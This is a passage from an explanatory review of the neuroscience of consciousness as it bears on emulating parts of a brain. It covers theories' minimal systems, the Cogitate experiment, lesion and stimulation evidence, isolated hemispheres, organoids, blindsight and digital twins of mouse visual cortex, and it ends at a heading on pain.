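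The table compares the conditions for brain tissue or a faithful equivalent, setting aside the objections to computer consciousness.

| Theory | Smallest suitable system | Could case B see? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A workspace, several processors and self-monitoring | No |
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons in a loop, perhaps with plasticity | Probably |
| Higher-order | A state and a representation of being in it | Only if it contains a monitor |
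| Integrated information | Two elements that affect each other | Yes, if its Φ is high enough once isolated |
| Midbrain or bodily regulation | Upper brainstem with a regulated body | Probably not |
| Dendritic integration | Two-compartment neurons in loops with the thalamus | Probably not without the thalamus |

### The small-network argument

Several of these systems are so small that few people would think them conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, turned this into a general objection. For each model of consciousness they considered, they argued that a tiny network could meet its stated conditions without being conscious. Their examples include:

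- Two neurons that excite each other, for theories based on recurrence.
- Three connected neurons that fire together, for theories based on synchrony.
- Seven neurons, for theories in which signals compete and the winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs. Three neurons compete, three supply input and one controls how closely the two must match.
- Two neurons that work like a thermostat, for theories based on a loop between perception and action. One senses the temperature and the other switches the heater.

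They also built a nine-neuron example against an early measure of complexity from Tononi and Gerald Edelman, a forerunner of Φ. It has three groups of three neurons, with weak connections between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of p bits, so it can be in any of 2^p states. The neurons in a group agree on one bit at a time by majority vote, and each vote takes half as long as the last:

100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2^p = 200(1 − 2^−p) milliseconds

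The total is below 200 milliseconds however large p is, so each group can have a huge range of states and still act as a unit within the time the measure allows. Making the neurons' states more elaborate raises the complexity without adding neurons.

Supporters of these theories could reply that consciousness also needs attention, intelligence or a large number of neurons. Herzog and colleagues answer that one extra input can add attention to a small network. On intelligence, they point out that a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people. They also imagine a line of 10 billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason why it should be more conscious than a line of three.

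The argument depends on an untestable intuition that small networks have no experiences. It still shows that the stated conditions are much weaker than the theories' supporters may have intended. A supporter can respond in three main ways.

One response is to accept tiny minds. Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as someone willing to do so, and integrated information theory also allows for them. Herzog and colleagues then ask whether connecting two conscious networks of three neurons would result in one mind, two, or several overlapping ones. Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate gives a definite answer. If the connection is weak, the joined network has a lower Φ than either half, and there are two minds. If the connection is strong enough for the whole to have the highest Φ, there is only one. For anyone who accepts tiny minds, almost any partial emulation with the right kind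 of loops might experience something, though it would be difficult to determine what.

Another response is to add conditions, as Lamme does with plasticity and workspace theorists do with self-monitoring. These conditions exclude the two-neuron network, but often make the smallest system only slightly larger. A programmer could give a toy network a workspace, a record of its own errors and synapses that change with learning. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used a highly simplified "minimal network" to model why people miss obvious but irrelevant stimuli. Anyone who thinks broadcasting and ignition are enough for consciousness should explain why such a simulation does not itself notice things.

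The third response is to treat a theory as true only of brains. Recurrence might distinguish conscious from unconscious vision in an otherwise normal person without producing consciousness in two neurons. This is close to Chalmers's idea that a neural correlate is sufficient only under certain conditions, and it fits the evidence best, since these theories rest mostly on experiments with whole, living brains. But such a theory gives little basis for judging whether an isolated visual cortex would be conscious. Dehaene and Naccache reject the restriction because they consider the details of the brain's implementation largely irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious.

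### The Cogitate experiment

Experiments could rule out some of the theories. The largest attempt so far is an adversarial collaboration run by the Cogitate Consortium. Before anyone collected data, supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on predictions and criteria for failure. Researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiment, and Ferrante and colleagues published the results in *Nature*.

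The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each image appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, left or right. Participants watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so some images mattered to the task and others did not. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways:

- Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and shows where activity occurs, in 120 people.
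- Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and gives precise timing, in 102 people.
- Electrodes inside the skull, in 34 patients with epilepsy.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of experience? | Prefrontal cortex carried category, but little or no orientation | Passed: the back of the cortex carried both |
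| How does it last? | Failed: no prefrontal ignition when the image disappeared | Passed overall, but orientation was not sustained |
| Which areas synchronise? | Failed on the agreed measure, with some support from another | Failed: no sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex |

The first test trained software to identify the category of an image from brain activity. Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, the software distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex. It could tell which way a face pointed from the back of the cortex but not from the prefrontal electrodes. Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back did not improve its accuracy.

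The second test produced the clearest problem for workspace theory, which predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. Weak equipment probably does not explain the result, because electrodes in visual areas detected responses to the disappearance, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same images appeared. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the image was shown, and it passed, although only 25 of the 657 electrodes there showed such activity.

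The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects. Its supporters attribute this to sparse recording, and only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Every participant had a frontal cortex, a thalamus and a brainstem, so the experiment cannot show that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, although the theory's supporters read its other results as evidence that it is.

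*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the experiment, and argues that the experiment revealed as much about the limits of the measurements as about the theories. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache still describe ignition as a well-established signature of conscious access. The prefrontal responses to new images are compatible with that view, but the theory still needs to explain how people notice that an image has gone.

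Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, and could not directly test the theories' mathematical or computational cores. A supporter of global workspace theory could therefore place the workspace in other regions and keep the theory. The smallest system the theory would accept would stay the same, but an emulator would have to look for it in those regions. The results also challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content, but not those in which it only makes content held elsewhere conscious.

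Some critics doubt that such collaborations can eliminate theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that each project takes years and compares only a few of more than two dozen theories, and that supporters can revise their theories afterwards. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from the INTREPID collaboration, adds that some theories need extra assumptions to make predictions about a shared experiment, so a failed prediction may be only weak evidence against them.

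Further tests are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. Another INTREPID protocol, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), concerns the small region of each eye's view where the retina has no light-sensitive cells. Integrated information theory predicts that differences in connections can distort the experience of space there even without neural activity. Neither paper reports results. A positive result in the blind-spot experiment would give people building an emulation a reason to keep silent neurons and their connections, even when deleting them would not change the activity of the rest.

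## Brain structures that consciousness depends on

Theories of consciousness differ on which structures an extracted system would need, but injuries, surgery and electrical stimulation provide evidence that does not depend on any one theory. An emulation can probably leave out a structure if people stay conscious after losing it. A structure whose loss ends consciousness may help generate experience, or it may only keep the rest of the brain awake.

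Wakefulness and experience can occur separately. A dreaming person has experiences while asleep. A patient in a vegetative state has their eyes open at times but shows no sign of awareness.

### Cerebellum

The cerebellum has about 80% of the human brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one. In 2015 Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China whose brain scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had been late to walk and speak and was still unsteady on her feet, but she was plainly conscious and could describe her symptoms. Adults who lose part of the cerebellum to a stroke or tumour have trouble with coordination, and sometimes with language, planning or emotional control, but generally stay conscious.

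The adult cases matter because, in a brain that develops without a cerebellum, other regions may take over some of the cerebellum's work. Together, the two kinds of case are strong evidence that the rest of the brain can support experience without the cerebellum. They do not show that an isolated cerebellum would feel nothing, an expectation that rests mainly on theory, such as integrated information theory's claim that the cerebellum's one-way, modular circuits have little Φ.

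### Brainstem

Damage to a far smaller area of the brainstem can put someone into a coma. Fischer and colleagues (2016) compared 12 patients with brainstem injuries that had caused a coma with 24 whose injuries had not. Ten of the 12 coma-causing injuries, but only one of the other 24, included a small area towards the back of the upper part of the pons, which is the middle section of the brainstem. Injuries to the front of the pons can instead cause locked-in syndrome, in which patients are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many can answer questions by moving their eyes.

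Stimulating the brainstem can have the opposite effect to injuring it. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun passed a current through the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brainstem, in anaesthetised cats. The slow waves in the cats' cortex gave way to the faster activity typical of waking. Brainstem neurons release chemicals such as noradrenaline across large areas of the cortex. They also act on it through the central thalamus, which *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* describes as an intermediary between the arousal systems and the cortex.

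These findings leave little doubt that wakefulness depends on the brainstem. It is much harder to show that the brainstem also contributes to experience itself, as Merker and Solms think, because a coma takes away both wakefulness and experience. Testing this would require destroying the critical area, replacing the signals it sends to the rest of the brain, and seeing whether experience returned, which nobody has done in a person.

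### Thalamus

Karen Ann Quinlan spent about ten years in a vegetative state. When Kinney and colleagues (1994) examined her brain after her death, they found the worst damage in the thalamus, not the cortex. Her brainstem was relatively intact, which may explain why she still had cycles of sleep and waking. One case with damage in several places cannot prove much, but larger groups of patients show a similar pattern. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* that thalamic damage is less common in minimally conscious patients, who show some signs of awareness, than in vegetative patients.

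The most direct evidence comes from stimulation. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) stimulated the thalamus of two macaque monkeys, targeting the central lateral nucleus, a small group of cells that receives signals from the brainstem and exchanges signals with the frontal and parietal cortex. The monkeys had been under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours and kept receiving the drug during stimulation. The team scored arousal before, during and after each of 261 stimulation blocks.

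During effective stimulation, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached with their arms and pulled away when someone pinched a toe. They became unresponsive again when the current stopped. The effect was strongest when the electrodes were near the centre of the nucleus, and at the effective sites only 50 pulses a second worked reliably, which suggests that the effect was specific.

Redinbaugh and colleagues also recorded from 845 neurons in the thalamus and two areas of cortex. Under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep, neurons in the central lateral nucleus and the deep layers of the cortex fired less than during waking, while neurons in the upper and middle layers did not. Effective stimulation raised deep-layer firing in the parietal area and restored some of the coordinated activity between layers and between the two cortical areas. The thalamus and deep cortical layers may therefore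 keep each other active, which would be a reason to extract them together.

The experiment measured behavioural arousal, and a monkey cannot say whether it felt anything. Its brainstem was also intact, so the current did not show that the thalamus and cortex could manage without one. Other studies support the main result while complicating it:

- Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, also roused anaesthetised monkeys and saw activity increase in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex.
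- *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* reports that 180 pulses a second woke monkeys but only partly reversed the drug's effects on brain activity.
- The review *Thalamus and consciousness* describes experiments in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus of awake animals, at other frequencies, disturbed consciousness or stopped behaviour.

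Stimulating the thalamus can raise or lower wakefulness, as one would expect of a control system, but this does not show whether the thalamus contributes to particular experiences. Recordings from awake people are more informative. In *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied five people who had electrodes in their brains as part of treatment for chronic headaches. The patients watched for a striped circle, whose contrast was sometimes so low that they might or might not see it, and responded by moving their eyes (Young, 2025, *New study identifies gateway to conscious perception*). The researchers matched the eye movements on seen and unseen trials so that the movements would not explain any difference in brain activity.

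When a patient saw the circle, activity in the intralaminar nuclei (which include the central lateral nucleus) and medial nuclei of the thalamus changed earlier and more strongly than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. According to Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, the researchers could also use this activity to predict whether the patient had seen the circle, more accurately than they could predict its contrast or the direction of the eye movement. Fang and colleagues conclude that these nuclei act as a gate, letting a stimulus into consciousness by driving the prefrontal cortex.

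The recordings show the order of events in five patients, but nobody stimulated the nuclei to test whether they cause perception. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* adds that doctors placed the electrodes according to medical need, so they may have missed some relevant regions. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, reviewed 37 articles on recordings from inside the human brain. They found other evidence of thalamic involvement, including a response about 250 milliseconds after people saw a faint face, but say it is unclear whether such activity is part of the experience, prepares for it or follows from it.

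*Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) describes an experiment that used ultrasound to alter thalamic activity in healthy people while they looked at barely visible images. Stimulating the front, lower part of the thalamus improved object recognition. This suggests that the thalamus affects perception in people who are already awake, but the improvement could have come from attention, better visual processing, or a change in the experience itself.

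### Front and back of the cortex

Few neuroscientists doubt that the cortex matters for the content of human experience. Damage to the primary visual cortex, for example, can leave someone blind even if their eyes work. The main dispute is over the prefrontal cortex, which is essential according to workspace theory and most higher-order theories but not according to other theories.

Some surgical patients have lost large parts of both frontal lobes and remained awake and able to hold a conversation. Boly and colleagues (2017) take such cases as evidence that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. Odegaard and colleagues (2017) object that the operations usually left some prefrontal tissue, which may have been enough to support it. The objection is fair, but it is weaker the less tissue remains. The cases at least suggest that an emulator would not need the whole prefrontal cortex.

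Evidence from electrical stimulation also seems to favour the back of the brain as the region that consciousness depends on. A current in the visual cortex often makes people see flashes or shapes. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) found that stimulating most of the prefrontal cortex rarely changed what patients reported experiencing, although stimulating parts of its lower and inner surfaces could evoke emotions or smells. Defenders of prefrontal theories can reply that neighbouring prefrontal neurons often represent different things, so a current that excites them all at once produces no recognisable pattern.

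Recordings have not settled the matter because people usually report what they see, and prefrontal activity might reflect the report. Stockart and colleagues tried to separate seeing from reporting in 29 patients. Using trials in which patients pressed a button, they trained software to tell from brain activity whether a patient had seen a faint face. They then applied it to trials that required no report and included faces of varying visibility. The software could distinguish the clearer faces from the fainter ones using activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not in the frontal or parietal cortex.

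This suggests that visual activity is not just a by-product of reporting. However, the ventral visual cortex may be responding to the strength of the image rather than to the experience. In another study that Stockart and colleagues review, showing people a clear picture first made them more likely to report seeing a degraded version of it, but did not change activity in higher visual areas. Those areas might therefore provide evidence that another region uses to produce the experience, or the earlier viewing might have changed what people reported but not what they saw.

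Some evidence also supports a role for the prefrontal cortex in consciousness. In an experiment that made patients wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare a response, it still reacted more strongly to patterns they saw than to those they missed, whatever the contrast. Recordings from monkeys that did not have to report anything also support this role. The Cogitate experiment found some information about images in the prefrontal cortex but more lasting activity at the back of the brain, though it could not show that the back is sufficient for consciousness. Someone emulating a brain to preserve sight would have good reason to keep the visual areas, but leaving out the prefrontal cortex would be an unresolved risk.

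### Children born almost without a cortex

Merker supports his brainstem theory with evidence from children who have hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres is missing at birth and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives, often with much of the thalamus. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he describes a week spent with five of these children, aged ten months to five years, and their families. The children were awake and responsive. They smiled, laughed and cried in ways that seemed to fit what was happening around them, and preferred certain people, toys or tunes.

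Merker also draws on experiments in which surgeons removed the cortex of rats soon after birth. The rats could still play, mate and raise young. They did so less skilfully than other rats, but their behaviour was more organised than a set of isolated reflexes.

Critics of the argument have three main objections:

1. Many of the children keep fragments of cortex, often at the back of the brain. Merker replies that these fragments are usually damaged and do not match what the children can do. Their hearing tends to be better than their sight, for example, although visual cortex is more likely to survive than auditory cortex.
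2. The behaviour might be unconscious. Vegetative patients sometimes smile, grimace or cry, and loving parents may read too much into a child's movements. This does not easily explain consistent preferences for particular people or music, although a system could learn to respond to familiar things without experiencing them.
3. A brain that never had much cortex may develop differently. An adult who suddenly loses most of the cortex typically enters a vegetative state if they survive.

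The developmental objection matters most for emulation because deleting the cortex from an emulated adult brain would be more like an adult's injury than like hydranencephaly. The abilities of children with hydranencephaly are therefore a poor guide to what would remain. Even so, Merker's evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a system without a cortex feels nothing, particularly if it came from a very young animal.

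Crows are another reason for caution because, as Young notes, they appear to have conscious perceptions but lack a layered cortex like ours. Their forebrains contain other densely connected regions that may do similar work, so consciousness may not need cortical layers but could still need something like a cortex.

### Single and divided hemispheres

One half of the cortex can support consciousness without the other. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, and patients can still describe their experiences afterwards, although they may have weakness on one side of the body and lose part of their visual field. In the Wada test, doctors briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time, and many people remain responsive.

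These patients keep a brainstem, a cerebellum and at least one side of the thalamus. Their cortex has about half the usual 16 billion neurons. Together with all the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, that makes under 9 billion, about a tenth of the number in a whole brain. If the cerebellum is unnecessary, a human-like subject needs at most roughly this many neurons. Children often recover better than adults from losing a hemisphere, and someone who deleted a hemisphere from an emulated adult brain might need to allow time for the other to adapt.

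Split-brain surgery keeps both hemispheres but cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between them. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga briefly showed patients a word on the left of a screen, so that only the right hemisphere received it. Patients often said they had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, but they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. Many researchers concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of experience.

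Pinto and colleagues (2017) questioned this interpretation after testing two patients. Wherever something appeared on the screen, both patients could report its presence and location, aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare images shown on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the patients had one consciousness with divided perception. Alternatively, the hemispheres may have shared simple information through connections below the cortex.

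Split-brain surgery leaves both hemispheres awake and connected to the body, the senses and the brainstem. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of sleep in split-brain patients, found that cutting the corpus callosum made slow waves less likely to cross between hemispheres but did not let one hemisphere sleep while the other was awake. Split-brain patients are therefore better evidence about whether a brain can contain two subjects than about whether part of a brain can be conscious in isolation.

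### Isolated hemispheres in awake patients

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, use "island of awareness" to mean a conscious system that receives no sensory information from the world or the body and cannot express itself through movement. Such a system might have something like a dream. They discuss three possible examples: a brain kept alive outside a body, a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected but left in the skull, and a brain organoid, which is a small piece of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

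A surgically disconnected hemisphere is the closest real counterpart to selective extraction in humans. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere from the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere, but leave it in place with its blood supply. The patient stays conscious through the other hemisphere, but nobody can test the disconnected one for consciousness through questions.

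*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises conflicting interpretations of brain scans of such patients. One study of two children found activity in the isolated hemisphere that resembled the pattern in minimally conscious patients. A larger study found that several of the isolated hemisphere's networks remained intact, including one that is active during daydreaming. But the same networks can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

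Colombo and colleagues instead recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp in ten children with severe epilepsy. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers compared recordings from up to a year before surgery with recordings from about seven months to three years afterwards. The children were awake for every recording, and the researchers removed any stretch that contained epileptic discharges.

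They looked first at slow waves, which rise and fall less than twice a second and are typical of deep sleep. They also measured how quickly the signal's power falls as its frequency rises. The fall roughly follows a rule:

P(f) = A × f^β

P(f) is the power at frequency f, A is a constant, and β is the spectral exponent, which is negative. If β is −2, the power at 1 hertz (one cycle a second) is 100 times the power at 10 hertz. If β is −3, it is 1,000 times the power at 10 hertz. The exponent becomes more negative when slow activity increases relative to fast activity, as it does in deep sleep, under many anaesthetics and in the vegetative state.

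After surgery, the isolated cortex of all ten children showed more slow-wave power and a more negative spectral exponent. The connected side showed no significant change in either measure. Colombo and colleagues then compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children. The exponents from the connected cortex resembled those of wakefulness, while those from the isolated cortex matched the two deeper stages of dreamless sleep. Since the connected side had also lost its links to the other hemisphere, the researchers think the slowing came mainly from losing signals from below the cortex.

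The isolated cortex's activity only partly matched sleep. It had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps produce, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than usual. In other experiments, slices or slabs of isolated cortex also produce slow waves by themselves, so slow waves may be what cortex does by default when nothing arouses it.

There is good reason to connect this activity with a lack of experience. During slow waves, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the communication between them that, according to many theories, is necessary for experience. People are also less likely to report a dream when woken from sleep with strong slow waves and little fast activity. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex was probably absent or reduced.

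The evidence falls short of proof for several reasons:

- Some people report experiences after waking from deep sleep. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, about 70% of awakenings from the deepest stage produced no report of experience, which leaves a substantial minority that did.
- People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves.
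- Scalp electrodes can miss small areas of waking activity, which recordings inside the skull have found in some sleepwalkers and people with similar conditions.
- The tissue was diseased, and its activity was already somewhat slow before surgery.

Researchers also validated the exponent on people whose brains were largely connected and who could report their experiences in at least some states. It may be less reliable for an isolated hemisphere. Stimulating the cortex magnetically and measuring the complexity of its response would be a stronger test, but Colombo and colleagues did not have those data.

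For emulation, the finding is more informative about arousal than about anatomy. An isolated hemisphere stays in a sleep-like state for years, even though it contains the cortical areas that support vivid experience in other people. A faithful emulation of that hemisphere, with no other input, should stay in that state too. The finding does not show whether artificial substitutes for the missing signals from the thalamus and brainstem would restore experience.

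### Revived pig brains

In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University took pig brains from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, began pumping a blood substitute through them. Over the next six hours, the brains used oxygen and sugar, their blood vessels responded to drugs, and some immune cells remained active. Neurons in slices from the brains could still fire. The team found none of the coordinated electrical activity that would suggest consciousness, although news reports described the brains as revived.

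That lack of activity is hard to interpret because the fluid contained a drug that suppresses the firing of neurons. The researchers had chosen the drug partly to protect the cells, and were prepared to use anaesthetics and cooling if coordinated activity appeared. In 2024 a team at Sun Yat-sen University reported electrical activity in the cortex of pig brains that it had kept alive outside the body, using a circuit that included a pig's liver. Some of the brains had been without blood for 50 minutes.

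A whole brain kept alive in this way would still have its cortex, thalamus and brainstem connected, so if it regained waking activity, it would be a much stronger candidate for experience than an isolated hemisphere. It would also test whether experience depends on a body from moment to moment. No experiment has yet shown waking activity in such a brain, and one that did might cause an animal great suffering that it could not express.

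### Brain organoids

Unlike the other cases, organoids have never been part of a brain. Most are a few millimetres across, partly because they lack the blood vessels needed to keep a larger piece of tissue alive. A typical cortical organoid has no sense organs, body or brainstem. Its neurons are immature, and they connect without the experience that shapes an animal's brain.

These are good reasons to doubt that present organoids are conscious, but some may not apply to future organoids. Researchers have joined organoids that resemble different brain regions, added light-sensitive cells, and connected organoids to a mouse's spinal cord, where the organoids' activity made muscle contract. Trujillo and colleagues (2019) recorded rhythmic activity from cortical organoids over several months. A statistical model trained on the brain activity of premature babies could roughly estimate the organoids'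 age, which suggests that some features of the activity develop similarly in both.

The comparison does not show that the organoids had a baby's experiences, or any at all. Similar rhythms can arise in networks with very different structures. Behaviour would not settle the question either, because if stimulating an organoid made a muscle twitch, nobody would know whether the twitch expressed a feeling. Researchers would have to judge by how closely the organoid resembled a conscious brain, without knowing which similarities matter. Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, which in principle allow very small systems to be conscious, give more reason for caution than workspace theory does.

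Colombo and colleagues note that an isolated human hemisphere avoids some objections to organoid consciousness because it developed inside a person who interacted with the world. A partial emulation copied from an adult animal would avoid them too, because its synapses would carry the effects of the animal's seeing, moving and being hurt. Evidence that organoids lack experience would therefore be only weak evidence that an emulated region with the same number of neurons lacks it.

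### What an extracted system would have to include

The evidence suggests the following requirements for a system that would have experiences much like those of the mammal it came from.

| Candidate for inclusion | Support for including it |
|---|---|
| Signals that keep the cortex awake | Very strong, from coma, anaesthesia and isolated hemispheres |
| The brainstem neurons that produce those signals | Weak if artificial signals can replace them, but untested |
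| Cortical areas that represent the experience | Strong for human sight, less certain for basic feelings |
| Central and higher-order thalamus, in a loop with the cortex | Moderate, from stimulation, injuries and human recordings |
| Prefrontal cortex | Disputed |
| Both hemispheres | Strong evidence that one is enough |
| Cerebellum | Strong evidence that it is unnecessary |
| A body and present sensory input | Dreams suggest that neither has to supply the content, but dreamers still have bodies |

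The strongest requirement is that the system be in the right state of activity. A system with all the right regions could still be unconscious if its activity resembled deep sleep, so an emulator would have to reproduce the chemical signals that change how neurons respond as well as the spikes that carry information about the world. Case B, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals, meets this requirement only if the model includes those chemical effects.

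The thalamus is the most important uncertain case. Leaving it out would save few neurons, and the evidence that it does more than wake the cortex has grown since 2020. An emulator who wanted to preserve an experience should keep the thalamic nuclei that exchange signals with the chosen cortical areas. Leaving those nuclei out can't be relied on to prevent an experience, because no experiment has shown that a cortex given suitable substitute input would produce none.

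## Candidate subsystems for sight, pain and pleasure

The brain structures in the previous section matter for experience in general. Emulating one particular experience, such as seeing a flash or feeling a burn, would also require whatever makes it that experience and not another. The evidence again comes mainly from electrical stimulation and injuries, and for pain these two sources implicate different brain areas.

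### Flashes and faces

When surgeons pass a current through the primary visual cortex of an awake patient, the patient sees a phosphene, a spot of light that does not come from the eye. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* quotes one description, "like a star in the sky". The spot appears where maps of the visual cortex predict, and it moves when the patient's eyes move. A current of 1 to 5 milliamps at the surface of the brain is enough to produce one. A much stronger current sometimes adds a second spot, mirrored across the horizontal midline of the visual field, perhaps because the current has spread to neighbouring cortex.

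Electrodes inside the cortex can make a person see something by affecting very little tissue. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* cites an estimate that they activate tens to thousands of neurons, and reports that people often see a featureless white dot. But these neurons may only trigger the experience, by starting activity that spreads through the rest of the brain.

*fMRI of Retina-Originated Phosphenes Experienced by Patients with Leber Congenital Amaurosis* describes an experiment by Meister and colleagues that gives some reason to think the activity must spread beyond the primary visual cortex. They applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of 22 healthy people, only some of whom saw phosphenes, and then scanned them while they looked at a checkerboard. The people who had seen phosphenes showed more activity in the areas just beyond the primary visual cortex, while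 the others showed slightly more in the primary visual cortex. This is only indirect evidence about what happens when a phosphene appears, because the experiment compared different people and scanned them during a different task.

Stimulating a later visual area can make a person see something much more complex than a dot. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes over the fusiform face area. When researchers stimulated one site as he looked in a mirror, he said that his features turned into a cartoon and that one eye "became someone else's". He also saw a face when his eyes were closed. Stimulating two other face-selective sites a centimetre away caused no distortion.

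These results show that a small region can determine what someone sees. They also give reason for caution about surrogate input, the artificial signals that would replace those from missing parts. Visual implants for blind people can produce single phosphenes fairly reliably, but *The impact of synchronous versus asynchronous electrical stimulation in artificial vision* (Moleirinho, Whalen and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers still do not understand how to combine them into images. Seeing a shape seems to require activity much closer to the natural pattern than an electrical current can produce.

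### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people apparently blind in the part of the visual field that the damaged area served. Some can still guess what is there far more often than chance, an ability called blindsight. *A little history goes a long way* traces its modern study to a 1967 report by Larry Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey about Helen, a monkey who still blinked at things and reached for them despite damage to the visual cortex on both sides.

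Helen's reaching could not show whether she saw anything. When Weiskrantz later tested human patients, he gave them "commentary keys", which they pressed after each guess to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus. Researchers now distinguish type 1 blindsight, in which patients guess well but report no awareness, from type 2, in which they report some awareness that something is there.

*The nature of blindsight* sets out two competing explanations. Patients may perceive things unconsciously, or they may have conscious vision so degraded that they do not describe it as seeing.

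Two case studies support the second explanation. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, then found in a further experiment that severely degraded conscious vision better explained her performance. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes another patient, SL, who could tell apart the orientation, colour, contrast and movement of things she said she had not seen. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no question with a four-point scale, she did better than chance only for contrast, and only when she reported seeing something. Her earlier "no" may have meant that the experience was too faint or too strange to count as seeing.

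Faint normal vision does not explain every case of blindsight. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* reports that patients do better on the blind side than on the normal one for certain stimuli, and that in one task they do worse as contrast increases. Faint normal vision would be unlikely to produce either result. Surviving islands of primary visual cortex explain some patients' abilities, but other patients have blindsight without any working part of that area.

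If blindsight is unconscious, a system can use visual information well without seeing, even when the rest of its brain is awake, so a good score on a visual task would be poor evidence that an emulation sees. If blindsight is degraded conscious vision, an emulation without a primary visual cortex might still see something.

### Digital twins of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists already have computer models, called "digital twins", that closely match the responses of mouse visual cortex. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) presents one trained on neural recordings from mice watching natural videos. It predicts the moment-to-moment responses of neurons in several visual areas, including their responses to noise patterns and static images, which were not part of its training. Its builders then made a twin of the mouse from the MICrONS project,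 which produced the cubic millimetre of reconstructed cortex described in the first section. The project also recorded the responses of more than 75,000 neurons, according to *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

The builders did not use the wiring diagram to train the twin. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes the general method, in which programmers train an artificial neural network on pairs of stimuli and responses until it can predict the response from the stimulus. In the 2025 model, much of the network is a shared "core" that captures what the visual systems of different mice have in common. The builders could reuse this core for a new mouse, so they needed little additional data to fit the model to it. The steps inside the core therefore cannot be copies of one animal's synapses.

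The twin is a simulation by the definitions in the first section, and it is close to what rewriting the visual cortex would produce. In case B, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals, each model neuron would instead affect the others through copies of the connections in the living cortex. The predicted responses alone might not distinguish the two models. But the second premise of the argument for emulation, that experience depends on causal organisation, would give no reason to expect the twin to see.

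The twin's predictions are also imperfect in ways that would matter to an emulator. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* notes that the twin tends to place the area a neuron responds to closer to the centre of the screen than traditional measurements do, although the traditional measurements may be less realistic. Twins are still useful to researchers. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used them to screen more than a million images per neuron, which nobody could do with a living mouse. It acknowledges that its conclusions rest mainly on predicted responses, but notes that earlier experiments have confirmed such predictions in animals.

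### Sensing pain and minding it

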